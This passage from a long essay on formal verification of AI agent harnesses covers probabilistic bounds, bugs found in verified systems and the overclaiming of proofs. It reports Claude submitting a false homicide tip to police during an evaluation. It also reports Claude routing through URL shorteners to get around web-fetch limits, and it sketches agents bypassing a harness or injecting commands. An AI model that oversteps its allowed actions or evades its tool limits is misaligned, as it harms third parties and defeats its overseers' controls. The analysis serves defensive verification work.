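Proofs about components are still worth pursuing. The contract in the lander example identifies the assumption that failed, which is more than most informal safety arguments do. But someone has to look for such assumptions, and the system also includes people. If the shop's staff hear that refunds are now "proved safe" and stop reviewing them, the agent may send more money to the wrong people than it did before the proof.

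A recent proposal extends contracts from the software to its surroundings. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that no single layer of checks can make an agent safe, because the relevant facts become available at different times. They propose three layers, each of which assumes what the previous one guarantees. Their example is a care robot told to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18, bring water if needed, and not disturb anyone's rest. The first layer checks the plan against the instructions and policies before the robot has observed anything. The second checks current conditions and blocks the visit to Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way. The third controls speed and movement while the robot drives.

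These guarantees are probabilistic. If the three layers meet their guarantees with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the chance that all three do is at least p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2, however their failures are related. If each probability is 99%, the chance that all three layers meet their guarantees is at least 97%. If each is 60%, the formula gives −20%, which is uninformative because a probability can't be negative anyway.

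The argument about timing is convincing for robots, since nobody can certify the state of a room before observing it, but a refund agent may not need the layer that controls movement. Bensalem and colleagues list estimating these probabilities as an open problem, because an agent's runs are not independent and conditions drift after deployment. A proof could put the probability for one layer close to 100%, within its assumptions, but the other layers would still need their own evidence.

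### How much a proof reduces the risk

The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of what a harness proof is worth. Suppose that harm to the shop in a given month can arise in three ways, with invented probabilities:

- a bug in the harness lets a forbidden action through: 0.5%
- the agent gets around the harness: 0.1%
- the agent takes a permitted action that turns out to be harmful: 2%

The chance that at least one of these happens is no more than their sum, 2.6%. If the shop proves the harness correct, and this removes the first item entirely, the bound falls only to 2.1%, about four-fifths of its original value.

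Removing the item entirely is generous, since a mistake in the specification or the compiler could still let something through. The 2.1% is an upper limit, so the true risk could be lower. The risk may also have fallen by less than half a percentage point if some months would have had both a bug and a harmful permitted action.

A proof helps most when the harness permits little, so it matters more if the shop also narrows what the agent may do. Suppose tighter refund rules cut the risk from permitted actions from 2% to 0.4%. The bound is then 1% without the proof and 0.5% with it, so the same proof now halves it.

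Counting incidents also treats a small loss and a ruinous one alike. Suppose a permitted mistake costs at most one day's cap, while a bug or a bypass could empty the shop's payment account:

| Source of harm | Chance in a month | Loss if it happens | Chance × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness bug | 0.5% | $1,000,000 | $5,000 |
| Bypass | 0.1% | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Harmful permitted action | 2% | $2,000 | $40 |

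By this measure, the proof removes $5,000 of the $6,040 expected loss, or more than four-fifths. The two calculations use the same probabilities but give opposite impressions of the proof. A company that reports how much a proof has reduced "risk" therefore needs to specify whether it means the number of incidents or their cost.

A more capable model would strengthen the case for the proof. If it found harness bugs ten times as often, the first figure would rise to 5% and the total without a proof to 7.1%. The total with a proof would stay at 2.1% if the other two figures didn't change. But they might rise too, because a model that is better at finding bugs is probably also better at finding ways around the harness.

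The 2% has to come from testing because it depends on how the model behaves. If 149 randomly chosen conversations produce no harmful action, the shop can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 2% per conversation. To show that it is below 0.1%, the shop would need 2,995 conversations without a failure. Both figures assume that the test conversations resemble real ones, which fraudsters will try to prevent. Moon and Varshney point to C³LLM, a method that calculates such confidence intervals for the risks of long conversations. They list a formal result combining these statistical guarantees with a proof about the harness as future work. For now, people have to combine the two by hand, as above.

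### A false tip to the police

A case from July 2026 shows how much can depend on actions that nobody thought to forbid. Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police, which the model filled in and submitted. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the message began, "I may have information regarding this case." It also mentioned seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

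Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) lists the model's instructions, as given in Anthropic's report. They barred the model from signing in to websites, opening accounts, buying things, entering personal data and submitting "anything destructive". Anthropic added that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions".

The police site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about it until Anthropic notified them nearly twelve weeks later. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the episode with others in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. The company says the cases it has identified so far had minimal real-world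 impact.

Instructions governed the agent in this run, with no verified harness in place, so the case does not show a proof failing. It is more useful to ask what a verified harness would have changed.

If the harness had enforced exactly the list in the instructions, it would still have let the tip through, because submitting a form was not on the list. The proof would have been correct. Some items on the list would also have been hard to enforce. Software can recognise a purchase if all payments go through one tool, but deciding whether an action counts as "anything destructive" requires judging its consequences.

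A rule against submitting forms would have stopped the tip, and it requires no judgment about whether the tip was true. But the rule is harder to write than it looks, because websites use forms for searching as well as for sending messages. Some forms also send their contents in an ordinary web address, so a harness that blocks only the usual type of form request would miss them. It is simpler to give the agent saved copies of pages and no network connection. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

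Another group of cases in Anthropic's report bears on complete mediation. Claude used URL shorteners, which create short addresses that forward to other addresses, to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. If a limit checks only the address the model supplies, a shortened address gets past it, much as a symbolic link got past the path check. Even if an engineer proved that such a limit rejects every address on a blocked list, the agent could still reach a blocked page.

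### Whether anyone could prove a whole system safe

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David "davidad" Dalrymple and colleagues including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposes going much further than verifying the harness. Its programme has three parts: a mathematical model of how the AI's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a bound on a probability.

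In terms of the assume-guarantee rule, the programme tries to describe E as well as M. If the model includes the shop's customers, bank and staff, a proof could cover whether money reaches the wrong people, as well as the arguments of a refund call. This moves the verification boundary outwards and adds the accuracy of the world model to the trusted base.

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro made a related case in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), arguing that people should demand proofs from powerful AI systems and from the hardware those systems run on. Their central idea is that nobody has to trust whoever writes a proof. An AI with unknown aims can deliver a program with a proof that the program meets a specification, and a small, simple checker can accept or reject the proof.

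Moon and Varshney's AI pipeline used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens (short pieces of text) per run. Even for a framework as small as PocketFlow, that is a modest cost for work that once took specialists a long time. Critics' doubts that formal methods could ever become cheap enough, given how few engineers use them, are now much weaker.

A general undecidability theorem is not much of an obstacle either. No algorithm can decide every interesting question about every possible program, but engineers can choose designs that are easy to verify and reject the rest, as Moon and Varshney recommend when they ask for narrow action interfaces.

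The world model is a more serious difficulty. Critics point out that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules for deriving what an action will do. Defenders answer that the basic laws behind everyday events are well known, and that each branch of engineering has tested models of its own materials and devices. Both can be true, because knowing the basic laws doesn't make it feasible to calculate from them how a new molecule will affect a human body. Engineers normally use approximations that suit one kind of problem, check them by experiment and leave generous safety margins. A proof that builds on such approximations is only as reliable as the experiments behind them.

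The specification is harder still, even in a world made entirely of software. It is feasible to prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, or that no input can make it leak a key. It is much harder to prove that an agent with internet access never triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database through a series of innocent-looking requests, because the proof would need a description of that database and of every other system the agent might reach. Formal methods have a much better record of protecting programs from outside interference than of preventing programs from harming the outside world.

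A narrower version of the provable safety programme avoids part of this problem. It aims to make important infrastructure, including software, cryptography and the chips that AI runs on, provably resistant to attack by AI. Here M is the thing being protected, and the specification can be short, for example that no adversary of a stated kind can extract a key. This seems achievable piece by piece, and it doesn't require anyone to define safe behaviour for an AI. However, a dangerous AI could still act through something outside the protected infrastructure, such as an unprotected computer or an employee it has persuaded.

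Proving a whole system correct is most plausible when the system is small and closed and the requirement is precise. The shop could come close to proving its daily cap for the whole system if the agent had no tool except `refund`, a single verified harness held the only payment key, and the underlying operating system was also verified. The shop would then have good grounds for telling its bank that the agent cannot pay out more than $2,000 a day, though not for telling customers that the agent will treat them fairly.

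## Where bugs have appeared in formally verified software

Proofs about agent harnesses are too recent to have much of a track record, but other verified software has been in use for years. Three investigations of that software recorded where each bug was.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research systems that keep data consistent across several servers. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) tested eleven compilers, including CompCert, which is verified. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reviewed cryptographic libraries from the company Cryspen, which the paper calls CE Labs.

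| Software | Bugs in unverified code | In the specification | In the proof or tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three distributed systems (2017) | 11 | 2 | 3 |
| CompCert (2011) | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Cryspen's libraries (2026) | 9 | 3 | 1 |

The CompCert row leaves out a few crashes whose location the paper doesn't give. The table's counts include only the bugs people found in the places they looked, so they aren't failure rates.

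### Unverified code

The three distributed systems are IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In each, several servers hold copies of the same data, and a protocol keeps the copies consistent even if a server crashes or the network loses a message. The developers had proved their implementations of these protocols correct, but an unverified "shim layer" connected them to the network and the disk.

Fonseca and colleagues read the source code to work out what the verified parts assumed about everything else. They then tested those assumptions with a tool that duplicated and reordered network packets and made disk operations fail. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two.

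Eleven of the sixteen bugs were in the shim layer or the libraries and runtime beneath it, and nine of these could crash or hang a server. Verdi, for example, regularly saved a snapshot of its data, but it erased the old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between the two steps lost the data. Another Verdi bug let a client inject extra commands. The server used line breaks to separate commands, so if an argument contained a line break, the server treated the rest as a new command. The verified protocol could not distinguish this command from an intended one.

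One of the eleven bugs is harder to classify. When a Verdi server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, another server ran out of stack memory while listing the requests the first had missed. The function that failed came from verified code, but its proof was still valid because it did not cover memory use.

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months searching for bugs and found none in the protocols, although they looked specifically for protocol bugs. Mature unverified systems have many such bugs. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no shim-layer bugs. The sample is small and consists of research prototypes, but it is good evidence that the proofs worked for the parts of the systems they covered.

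The compiler study supports the same conclusion. Yang and colleagues built Csmith, which generates random C programs. C doesn't define what some programs should do, so Csmith had to avoid 191 kinds of undefined behaviour to ensure that each program had only one correct result. The team compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs of the resulting programs. A compiler whose output differed from the majority probably had a bug.

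"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing that led to reports of more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two of the most widely used compilers. The testing also found bugs in CompCert, a formally verified compiler. CompCert mishandled a comparison between a negative number and a truth value, so a function that should have returned 1 returned 0. This bug and five like it were in the front end, the part that first interprets the source code, which had no proof at the time. CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proof to cover some of that code.

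Yang and colleagues found bugs in the middle stage of every compiler they tested except CompCert. That stage rearranges a program to make it faster. By early 2011 they had tested CompCert for about six years of processor time, and its development version was the only compiler in which they could not find wrong output.

### Specifications with something missing

IronFleet's specification did not require the server to carry out each request exactly once. Clients resend a request when they suspect the network lost it, so a server needs to recognise duplicates. IronFleet's code did this correctly, but when Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, the program still passed verification.

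The developers replied that they had known about the gap and had not set out to prove exactly-once behaviour. They added a comment to the code to make this clear. Whether or not this counts as a bug, the same gap could affect the online shop from the previous section. If its harness retries a $100 refund after losing the bank's confirmation, the shop may pay twice, even though each payment satisfies a rule that caps single refunds at $100.

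The other specification bug was in a sample client program for Chapar. The program was supposed to check that a photo had arrived whenever the post announcing it had arrived. Instead it checked again that the post had arrived, which was always true at that point, so the check could never fail. The rule about an empty list in the PocketFlow experiment had the same flaw.

CompCert's specification bugs came from its description of the PowerPC processor. One instruction takes a 16-bit number no lower than −32,768, but the description left out this limit. CompCert could therefore produce the instruction with the number −44,432, and its proof still held. The assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected the instruction, so the mistake did no further damage.

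Even short specifications that other people use as a reference can be wrong. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) reports defects in 16 of 189 reference specifications in one set of verification problems and 18 of 161 in another.

### KRACK and the proof of the Wi-Fi handshake

The best-known case of a gap like this concerns WPA2, the security standard that protected most Wi-Fi networks in the 2010s. When a device joins a network, it and the access point exchange four messages, called a handshake, to establish a fresh encryption key. In 2005, Changhua He and colleagues published a proof that an attacker can't learn this key and that the two sides agree on the key and on each other's identity. The proof covered a mathematical model of the handshake and did not cover any manufacturer's code.

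In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published an attack on the handshake called KRACK, short for "key reinstallation attack". It relies on the fact that WPA2 encrypts each packet using the key together with a packet number, and that no number may occur twice with the same key. The attack works like this:

1. The device receives the third message, installs the key and starts its packet numbers from the beginning. It sends the fourth message to confirm.
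2. The attacker blocks the fourth message.
3. The access point gets no confirmation, so it sends the third message again, as the standard tells it to.
4. The device installs the same key a second time and resets its packet numbers. Its next packets reuse numbers that it has already used with this key.

The encryption combines each packet with a stream of bits that depends only on the key and the packet number. If P₁ and P₂ are two packets that share the stream S, the attacker sees P₁ ⊕ S and P₂ ⊕ S, where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. Combining what the attacker sees cancels the stream:

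> (P₁ ⊕ S) ⊕ (P₂ ⊕ S) = P₁ ⊕ P₂

An attacker who can guess the first packet, for example because it is a standard request, can then read the second.

The 2005 proof remained correct, because the attacker never learns the key and both sides still agree on it. But the proof did not model when a device installs the key or include a rule against installing the same key twice. Vanhoef and Piessens made this point. Manufacturers could fix the problem with an update that refuses to reinstall a key already in use.

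A careful reader of the proof in 2005 could have known what it covered. It was difficult to notice that key installation mattered, and nobody published an attack that exploited it until 2017.

### Checkers and translators

The software that checks proofs can also have bugs. Fonseca and colleagues found three in IronFleet's verification tools. One stopped verification from working, which doesn't create false confidence. The other two were more serious because they could make the tools accept incorrect programs. One of these was caused by incompatible libraries, and the other occurred when the operating system sent the tool a signal.

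IronFleet uses Dafny, as Moon and Varshney did for the PocketFlow loop. Dafny relies on a second verifier, Boogie, which in turn uses a solver called Z3. *Model-Based Testing of an Intermediate Verifier Using Executable Operational Semantics* (2025) describes a test of Boogie on 3 million generated programs. Boogie never accepted a program that the test had shown to be incorrect, but it failed to verify about a fifth of the correct ones. Failures of this kind waste users' time but do not lead them to trust an incorrect program.

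The result is reassuring, though it provides less evidence about Z3. Solvers like Z3 sometimes accept false statements, and finding these errors usually takes specially constructed inputs that random generation is unlikely to produce. *Crash-free Deductive Verifiers* (2026) lists faults that random inputs exposed in another verifier, VerCors.

### The libcrux dispute

Cryspen's main product is libcrux, a cryptographic library written in Rust. According to Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt*, projects at Google and the messaging service Signal use the company's libraries. Cryspen promoted libcrux as "formally verified" and as offering "the highest level of assurance". To verify parts of it, the company uses a tool called hax to translate the Rust code into F*, a language for writing programs together with proofs.

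In November 2025 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda reported that libcrux produced different keys from the same starting data on two kinds of computer. The bug was in unverified fallback code for ARM processors that lack a particular instruction. The code passed the wrong arguments, which corrupted the results of a hash function that the rest of the calculation depended on.

Cryspen fixed the bug. Nadim Kobeissi, whose company Symbolic Software sells cryptographic audits, complained that Cryspen did so without telling its users. On 5 February 2026 he published the company's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography*, which described further bugs in Cryspen's libraries and accused the field of "verification theater".

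Integer overflow caused one of the more serious bugs. The library hpke-rs numbers the messages it encrypts and, as in WPA2, must never use a number twice with the same key. It stored the number in 32 bits, which allow about 4.3 billion values. Going past the last value would crash a developer's test build, but in the build that customers run, the count silently returned to zero and the library began to reuse numbers. The existing check compared the count with a value too large for 32 bits to hold, so it could never trigger. The bug took one line to fix, and few applications send enough messages under one key to encounter it.

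A fault added to the post in March was in unverified code that called Cryspen's verified decryption function. The function correctly returned an error when it received a corrupted message, but the calling code treated any error as fatal, so one bad message could crash the whole process. The correct error handling was already there, but somebody had commented it out.

The bug that most clearly affected users, reported in the later paper, involved the order in which different versions of the code stored bytes. It caused decryption failures in Signal's post-quantum encryption.

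#### Bhargavan's reply

Kobeissi says that Cryspen blocked Symbolic Software on GitHub, closed its proposed fixes and accused it of bad faith, and that Cryspen's chief executive adopted the same fixes four days later.

Cryspen's chief research scientist, Karthikeyan Bhargavan, replied on 12 February in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026). Bhargavan acknowledged two of the bugs, including one in the fallback code, which Bhargavan had written ("mea culpa"). Bhargavan explained that the guarantees cover only the verified modules, that libcrux was a young library still in pre-release, and that users must also trust the compiler, hax and F*, and said that Cryspen had begun revising its documentation that week to make these points clearer.

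It also said, "So far, no bugs have been found in the verified code", and invited readers to report any.

Kobeissi answered the same day with Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026). The post describes one false statement in a proof and two errors in the specification of ML-KEM, a standard method designed to resist quantum computers for agreeing on a secret key.

#### A wrong constant in the specification

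ML-KEM compresses numbers to save space and later expands them again. Expanding a compressed value x that occupies d bits means calculating 3329·x / 2ᵈ and rounding to the nearest whole number. Programmers usually round by adding half the divisor before dividing and then dropping the remainder. Here the divisor is 2ᵈ, so the right formula is:

> ⌊(3329·x + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ⌋

Cryspen's specification added 1,664 instead of 2ᵈ⁻¹ when expanding a compressed value. Adding 1,664 is correct for compression, where the divisor is 3,329, and someone had evidently used it for both operations. With d = 4, expanding 0 should give 0, but the specification gave ⌊1664/16⌋ = 104.

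Kobeissi writes that the specification is wrong for every input at all five values of d that the standard uses. This is true at d = 1, 4, 5 and 10, but at d = 11 the specification is wrong for 640 of the 2,048 possible inputs and correct for the rest, including 0.

The Rust code used the correct formula, so an attempt to prove that it matched the faulty specification should have failed and exposed the mistake. But the build settings made F* accept the proof without checking it, so the error remained from August 2024, when the specification was first written, until Kobeissi compared the specification with the published standard.

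#### A proof that nobody ran

The third error was in a proof about code that unpacks 12-bit numbers. One step gave the bound on each result as 1 bit instead of 12. A developer had apparently copied the step from the 1-bit version and left the number unchanged.

F* should reject a false statement like this one. But checking the module took a long time, and Cryspen's build put it on a list of "slow modules" that F* accepted without checking unless someone changed a setting. Kobeissi searched the repository and found no script or automated job that ever changed it. Meanwhile, three places in the same repository described the module differently:

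- The file `verification_status.md` had "yes" for all three levels of checking, including correctness.
- A comment at the top of the module gave its status as "Lax", which means that F* skips the actual proofs.
- The build settings accepted the proof by default.

Bhargavan had written that Cryspen runs verification automatically and that any change "must reverify all the code" before it goes in. The two accounts are compatible if the automated job ran every time but skipped the slow modules. The job would then pass whether or not those modules' proofs were correct.

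Bhargavan's statement about verified code holds on a narrow reading, because none of the three errors made the running program give a wrong answer. But this is a weak defence, since the reply itself counts specification errors among the bugs of an earlier library, HACL\*. Anyone who used Cryspen's status file to find out which code was verified would also have included a module even though the standard build had never checked its proof, which could not have passed.

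#### Signatures

Kobeissi next examined the library's code for ML-DSA, a standard for digital signatures. A program that checks these signatures must reject any that contain a number above a certain limit. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen's libcrux* (2026) reports that, for one version of the standard, libcrux used a limit of 1,048,380 instead of 524,092. The signature format can't hold a number above 524,288, so the check never rejected anything. A dishonest signer could therefore produce signatures that libcrux accepted and other programs rejected. This code was unverified. Cryspen fixed this bug and a related one on 4 March and credited the discoverer.

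The same post describes a mistake in the specification of multiplication for certain Intel instructions. The function takes x and y but multiplies x by itself. Kobeissi concludes that proofs relying on the specification are worthless, since F* could accept incorrect code.

That seems too strong. By Kobeissi's own description, F*'s solver has no access to the faulty definition. It uses a list of unproved statements that correctly describe real multiplication, so proofs that rely only on these statements may well be right about what the processor does. But the definition and the statements contradict each other, so a future proof that used both could establish anything. This is a serious flaw in the foundations, even if it has not led to a false result.

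#### Conduct and commercial interests

Kobeissi submitted the first fixes on 3 and 4 February and published the accusations on the 5th, which gave Cryspen very little time to respond. Security researchers often give companies weeks or months. The posts also name the individual developers who introduced several of the bugs. Bhargavan asked reviewers to "work with us constructively" and to report vulnerabilities by email.

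Kobeissi also has a commercial interest. Symbolic Software sells audits, and in May it released a competitor to hpke-rs, which it advertised with benchmarks against Cryspen's version. Anyone can still confirm that the bugs were real by comparing the code with the published standards, and Cryspen's own fixes confirm several of them. But his commercial interest is a good reason to check the broader conclusions separately, as the examples of d = 11 and the multiplication rule suggest.

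By June the paper listed thirteen vulnerabilities, eleven of them new. Kobeissi uses "verification theatre" for the gap between what a project claims to have verified and what it has verified. Such a gap can arise without intent to deceive, for example when a status file falls out of date, although the term suggests a performance.

A follow-up paper about hax itself, *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026), presents five deliberately flawed programs that compile, pass their tests and go through hax's translation from Rust to F* without a warning. In some of them, the F* version behaves differently from the Rust original, so a proof about the F* version doesn't apply to the Rust code. The flaws are demonstrations of what hax would miss, not bugs found in Cryspen's products.

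#### The comparison with AWS

Kobeissi compared Cryspen's libraries with AWS-LC, Amazon's cryptographic library, parts of which are verified. The same types of failure occurred in both. According to Kobeissi, Amazon handled them better because it documented its proofs systematically, ran them automatically and was clear about their scope.

*Verified Cryptographic Code for Everybody*, an account of the Amazon work, illustrates the last point. It describes AWS-LC as a general-purpose library, then names the two algorithms the team verified, AES-256-GCM and SHA-384, and the two properties it proved about them. Readers can therefore tell that the rest of the library isn't covered. Red Sky Alliance adds that Amazon keeps machine-readable records of what it has verified on which platforms. Such a record could have prevented the contradiction over Cryspen's slow module if the build had generated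 it automatically.

### The record in favour of verification

HACL\*, the older library that Bhargavan helped develop, has been in use since 2017, including in Firefox and Linux. Its developers wrote 245,000 lines of verified F\* code, which a compiler turns into 135,000 lines of C and assembly. Another 1,800 lines of C are unverified connecting code, or "stubs".

Bhargavan reports that the project found two errors in its specifications in nine years, which required changes to both code and proofs. More often, users found bugs in the stubs, typically on computers the team had not tested. The stubs are little more than 1% the size of the generated code, so the bugs were heavily concentrated there. This account comes from one of the library's creators, who doesn't say how many stub bugs there were. But the code is public and millions of people run it, so a serious error in the verified part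 would have had a good chance of being found.

Verification can also be useful when it finds no vulnerabilities. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) describes a campaign that found no previously unknown memory-safety vulnerabilities in code that others had already tested heavily, though it found incorrect documentation and a few missing safety annotations. For each function it covered, the campaign replaced good evidence from tests with a proof that certain errors can't occur.

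Less thoroughly tested code has more bugs left to find. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and had found bugs that people had missed for years.

Claude's proofs are about the compiled code that the computer runs, so they don't require trusting the compiler or translators such as hax. Google DeepMind took the same approach to Signal's software in November. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) reports 6.5 million lines of AI-written proof about the app's machine code. The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that people have to trust. That is 0.4% of the total, but a single line could contain either kind of bug found in such material before, CompCert's missing limit or Cryspen's wrong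 constant.

### What carries over to agent harnesses

Like Verdi, a verified harness depends on the ordinary code around its proved core. If the parser that reads the model's output treats a line break as the end of a command, a model could add a second command by putting a line break in a file name, much as Verdi's clients could. The gaps in early versions of Tether were also outside the proved engine.

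People reviewing a verified harness therefore have good reason to start with the parser, the tools and the settings. But the proportions in the table are not a reliable forecast, because each investigation included only a few projects and covered some parts more thoroughly than others.

HACL\*'s good record is also hard to apply to AI agents. Almost all of the library's code is verified, and each cryptographic function does one task with one correct answer. In an agent, the verified loop may be a hundred lines, surrounded by a model, a set of tools and an operating system. HACL\*'s record supports some confidence in that loop, but not in the components around it.

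A capable model may also be more likely to trigger bugs in the unverified parts, because it can try one route after another, as Claude did with URL shorteners. Most of the bugs in the distributed systems needed an unlucky crash or a lost packet to trigger them.

Cryptographers can compare a specification with a public standard. Kobeissi could identify the wrong constant because the standard gives the right formula. There is no such standard for a particular shop's refund policy, so only a person who knows what the manager wanted can spot a wrong limit.

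## How proofs about a harness are misreported as proofs of safety

A company can publish a sound proof, list every assumption behind it, and still leave most people with the wrong idea of what it proved. This usually happens through an overclaim, a stated or implied claim that goes beyond its evidence. It can happen without anyone lying, and the person who broadens a claim may not be the one who first made it.

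### Five ways to widen a claim

The online shop with the proved $100 refund limit could widen its claim in each of these ways:

| Change | Original sentence | Widened sentence | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| From part to whole | "The refund check never approves more than $100." | "The agent never pays out more than $100 at a time." | That every payment the agent can make goes through the check |
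| From one property to "safe" | "The agent cannot issue a refund above $100." | "The agent handles refunds safely." | What "safely" includes, and tests of those things |
| From description to running software | "We proved a Lean description of the harness correct." | "We proved our harness correct." | That the running code behaves as the description does |
| From conditional to unconditional | "If only the harness holds the payment key, no refund exceeds $100." | "No refund exceeds $100." | That nobody and nothing else holds the key |
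| From the version proved to the version shipped | "Version 2.3, with the limit set to 100, passed verification." | "Our harness is formally verified." | A new run of the proof on the current code and settings |

A claim that goes beyond the proof can still be true. If the refund check is the agent's only way to move money, the agent never pays out more than $100 at a time, though the shop hasn't shown this yet. "The agent handles refunds safely" is harder to justify, because the shop would first have to define "safely" and then test the agent.

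Some of these changes are harder to spot than others. A reader who sees "the agent" can ask what the agent consists of, but nothing in "No refund exceeds $100" shows that the original claim began with "if".

The version problem gets worse as releases become more frequent. If a team ships a new harness every week but reruns its proof only every thirteen weeks, it sells an unproved version for twelve of those weeks. Most of the changes may be harmless, but the customer can't determine from the proof which ones are.

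Companies can also combine the changes. "Our agent is provably safe" manages all five in five words.

### How much misreporting is on record

Harness proofs in particular are not often misreported as proofs of safety. The main cases are an engineer's post about a toolkit for building agents, Amazon's marketing of two products, and a research paper on a defence called CaMeL. Only the post involves a formal description of a harness's code, and the exaggeration there came from readers. No developer in these cases announced that an agent was safe because its harness had a proof. The phrase "AI safety guarantees" in the title of the PocketFlow paper comes closer to that claim, though the paper lists what the guarantee leaves out.

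Nobody seems to have surveyed such announcements systematically. A few cases are enough to show how a proof about a harness gets reported as a proof of safety, but not how often this happens.

### The Claude Agent SDK

Boris Cherny's post about the Claude Agent SDK reported success at finding bugs. According to Tolmach and Klaus, Cherny gave Opus 5.5 a couple of short prompts, and the model described the code in Lean and sometimes in TLA+, a language for modelling systems that do several things at once. This led to sixteen sets of changes that fixed bugs and race conditions, which are errors that depend on which of two simultaneous operations finishes first. Nothing in their account suggests that Cherny called the SDK correct or safe.

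The accuracy of the formal description doesn't matter very much for finding bugs. If the description contains an error that the code doesn't, an engineer tries to reproduce the bug, fails, and has wasted an hour. When the description reveals no bugs, there is nothing to reproduce, so this check can't expose its errors. The same Lean file can therefore be good evidence that the code had sixteen bugs but poor evidence that none are left.

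AI models often write inaccurate descriptions of software. Tolmach and Klaus cite SysMoBench, a benchmark whose developers asked Claude to describe etcd, a database that uses the Raft protocol to keep copies of its data on several servers. Claude returned essentially the description in the appendix of the original Raft paper. That description passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. In another case, a model described votes between servers as a set in which old votes pile up, whereas the real program overwrites each old vote with the new one. Across the leading models tested, the descriptions scored near 100% on syntax but around 46% on agreement with the actual code.

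The statement being proved can go wrong too. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from a paper on FaithformBench, a test of AI models that translate mathematics into Lean. The researchers supplied a deliberately false step:

> If 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51.

The right answer is 45, because 3ˣ⁺² = 9 · 3ˣ = 9 · 5. The translating model wrote this step in Lean but declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the "if" part is never true, and Lean will accept a proof that it implies any answer, including 51. This is the same problem as the empty list in the PocketFlow experiment.

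People miss such errors as well. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) audited CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 programming problems with formal specifications in Lean, and found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of them. Its creators had accepted all 80. The audit in the previous section, which found 18 defects among 161 problems, was evidently of the same benchmark, so the count depends heavily on how strictly the auditor reads. Using a second AI model to check the specifications is only a partial solution. In one study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty specifications.

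None of this makes Cherny's claim of sixteen fixes wrong. Some readers turned "a model found bugs by formalising code" into "verification is now a prompt away" by making at least two of the five changes. They moved from a description to the running software, and from whichever properties the model happened to check to correctness in general. The fixes also changed the code, so any proof about the earlier code would need to be rerun. Tolmach and Klaus have a commercial interest in warning against that reading, because a verification firm benefits if customers believe that experts still have to check the description and the specification. But the benchmark results they rely on come from other people and support the same warning.

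Cherny's method has since been packaged as an add-on for coding agents, Pi's *agent-formal-verify*. Its documentation accurately states that the agent "models selected parts of your code".

### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon's case is different because the company itself used the strongest wording. Automated Reasoning checks are a feature of Amazon Bedrock, the company's service for running AI models. They compare a model's answer with a customer's written rules, such as a bank's lending criteria, and return a verdict such as VALID or INVALID. They check text and don't prove anything about a harness, but their marketing raises the same problem.

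Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues (2026), in *Prove It, Part 2*, explain the process with a mortgage. Suppose a chatbot tells a customer that $30,000 down on a $350,000 house qualifies for a conventional mortgage. First, AI models translate the answer into logic:

> downPaymentAmount = 30000, purchasePrice = 350000, mortgageType = CONVENTIONAL

Then a solver compares these values with the bank's rules. The down payment is 30,000 / 350,000, or 8.57%. One rule excludes conventional mortgages when the down payment is below 20%, so the verdict is INVALID, and the bank can see which rule the answer broke.

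The solver's step is mathematically sound, but the translation has no proof. Neither does a second translation, in which AI models extract the rules from the bank's document. If that extraction turned 20% into 2%, the solver would determine that 8.57% is above the limit and would not flag the chatbot's answer. The customer would get the wrong advice even though the solver's logic was correct.

Amazon lets customers review and test the extracted rules. Several models also translate each answer in parallel, and if their translations disagree, the customer gets a verdict of "ambiguous". Comparing translations should catch mistakes that only one model makes, but it will help less when a vague variable description misleads all of them in the same way.

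#### What the 99% measures

The advertised figure is "up to 99% verification accuracy". Buliani and colleagues say it falls short of 100% because AI models do the translating. They say it comes from a set of test questions from Carnegie Mellon University, on which more than 99% of the answers the system marked VALID were in fact valid.

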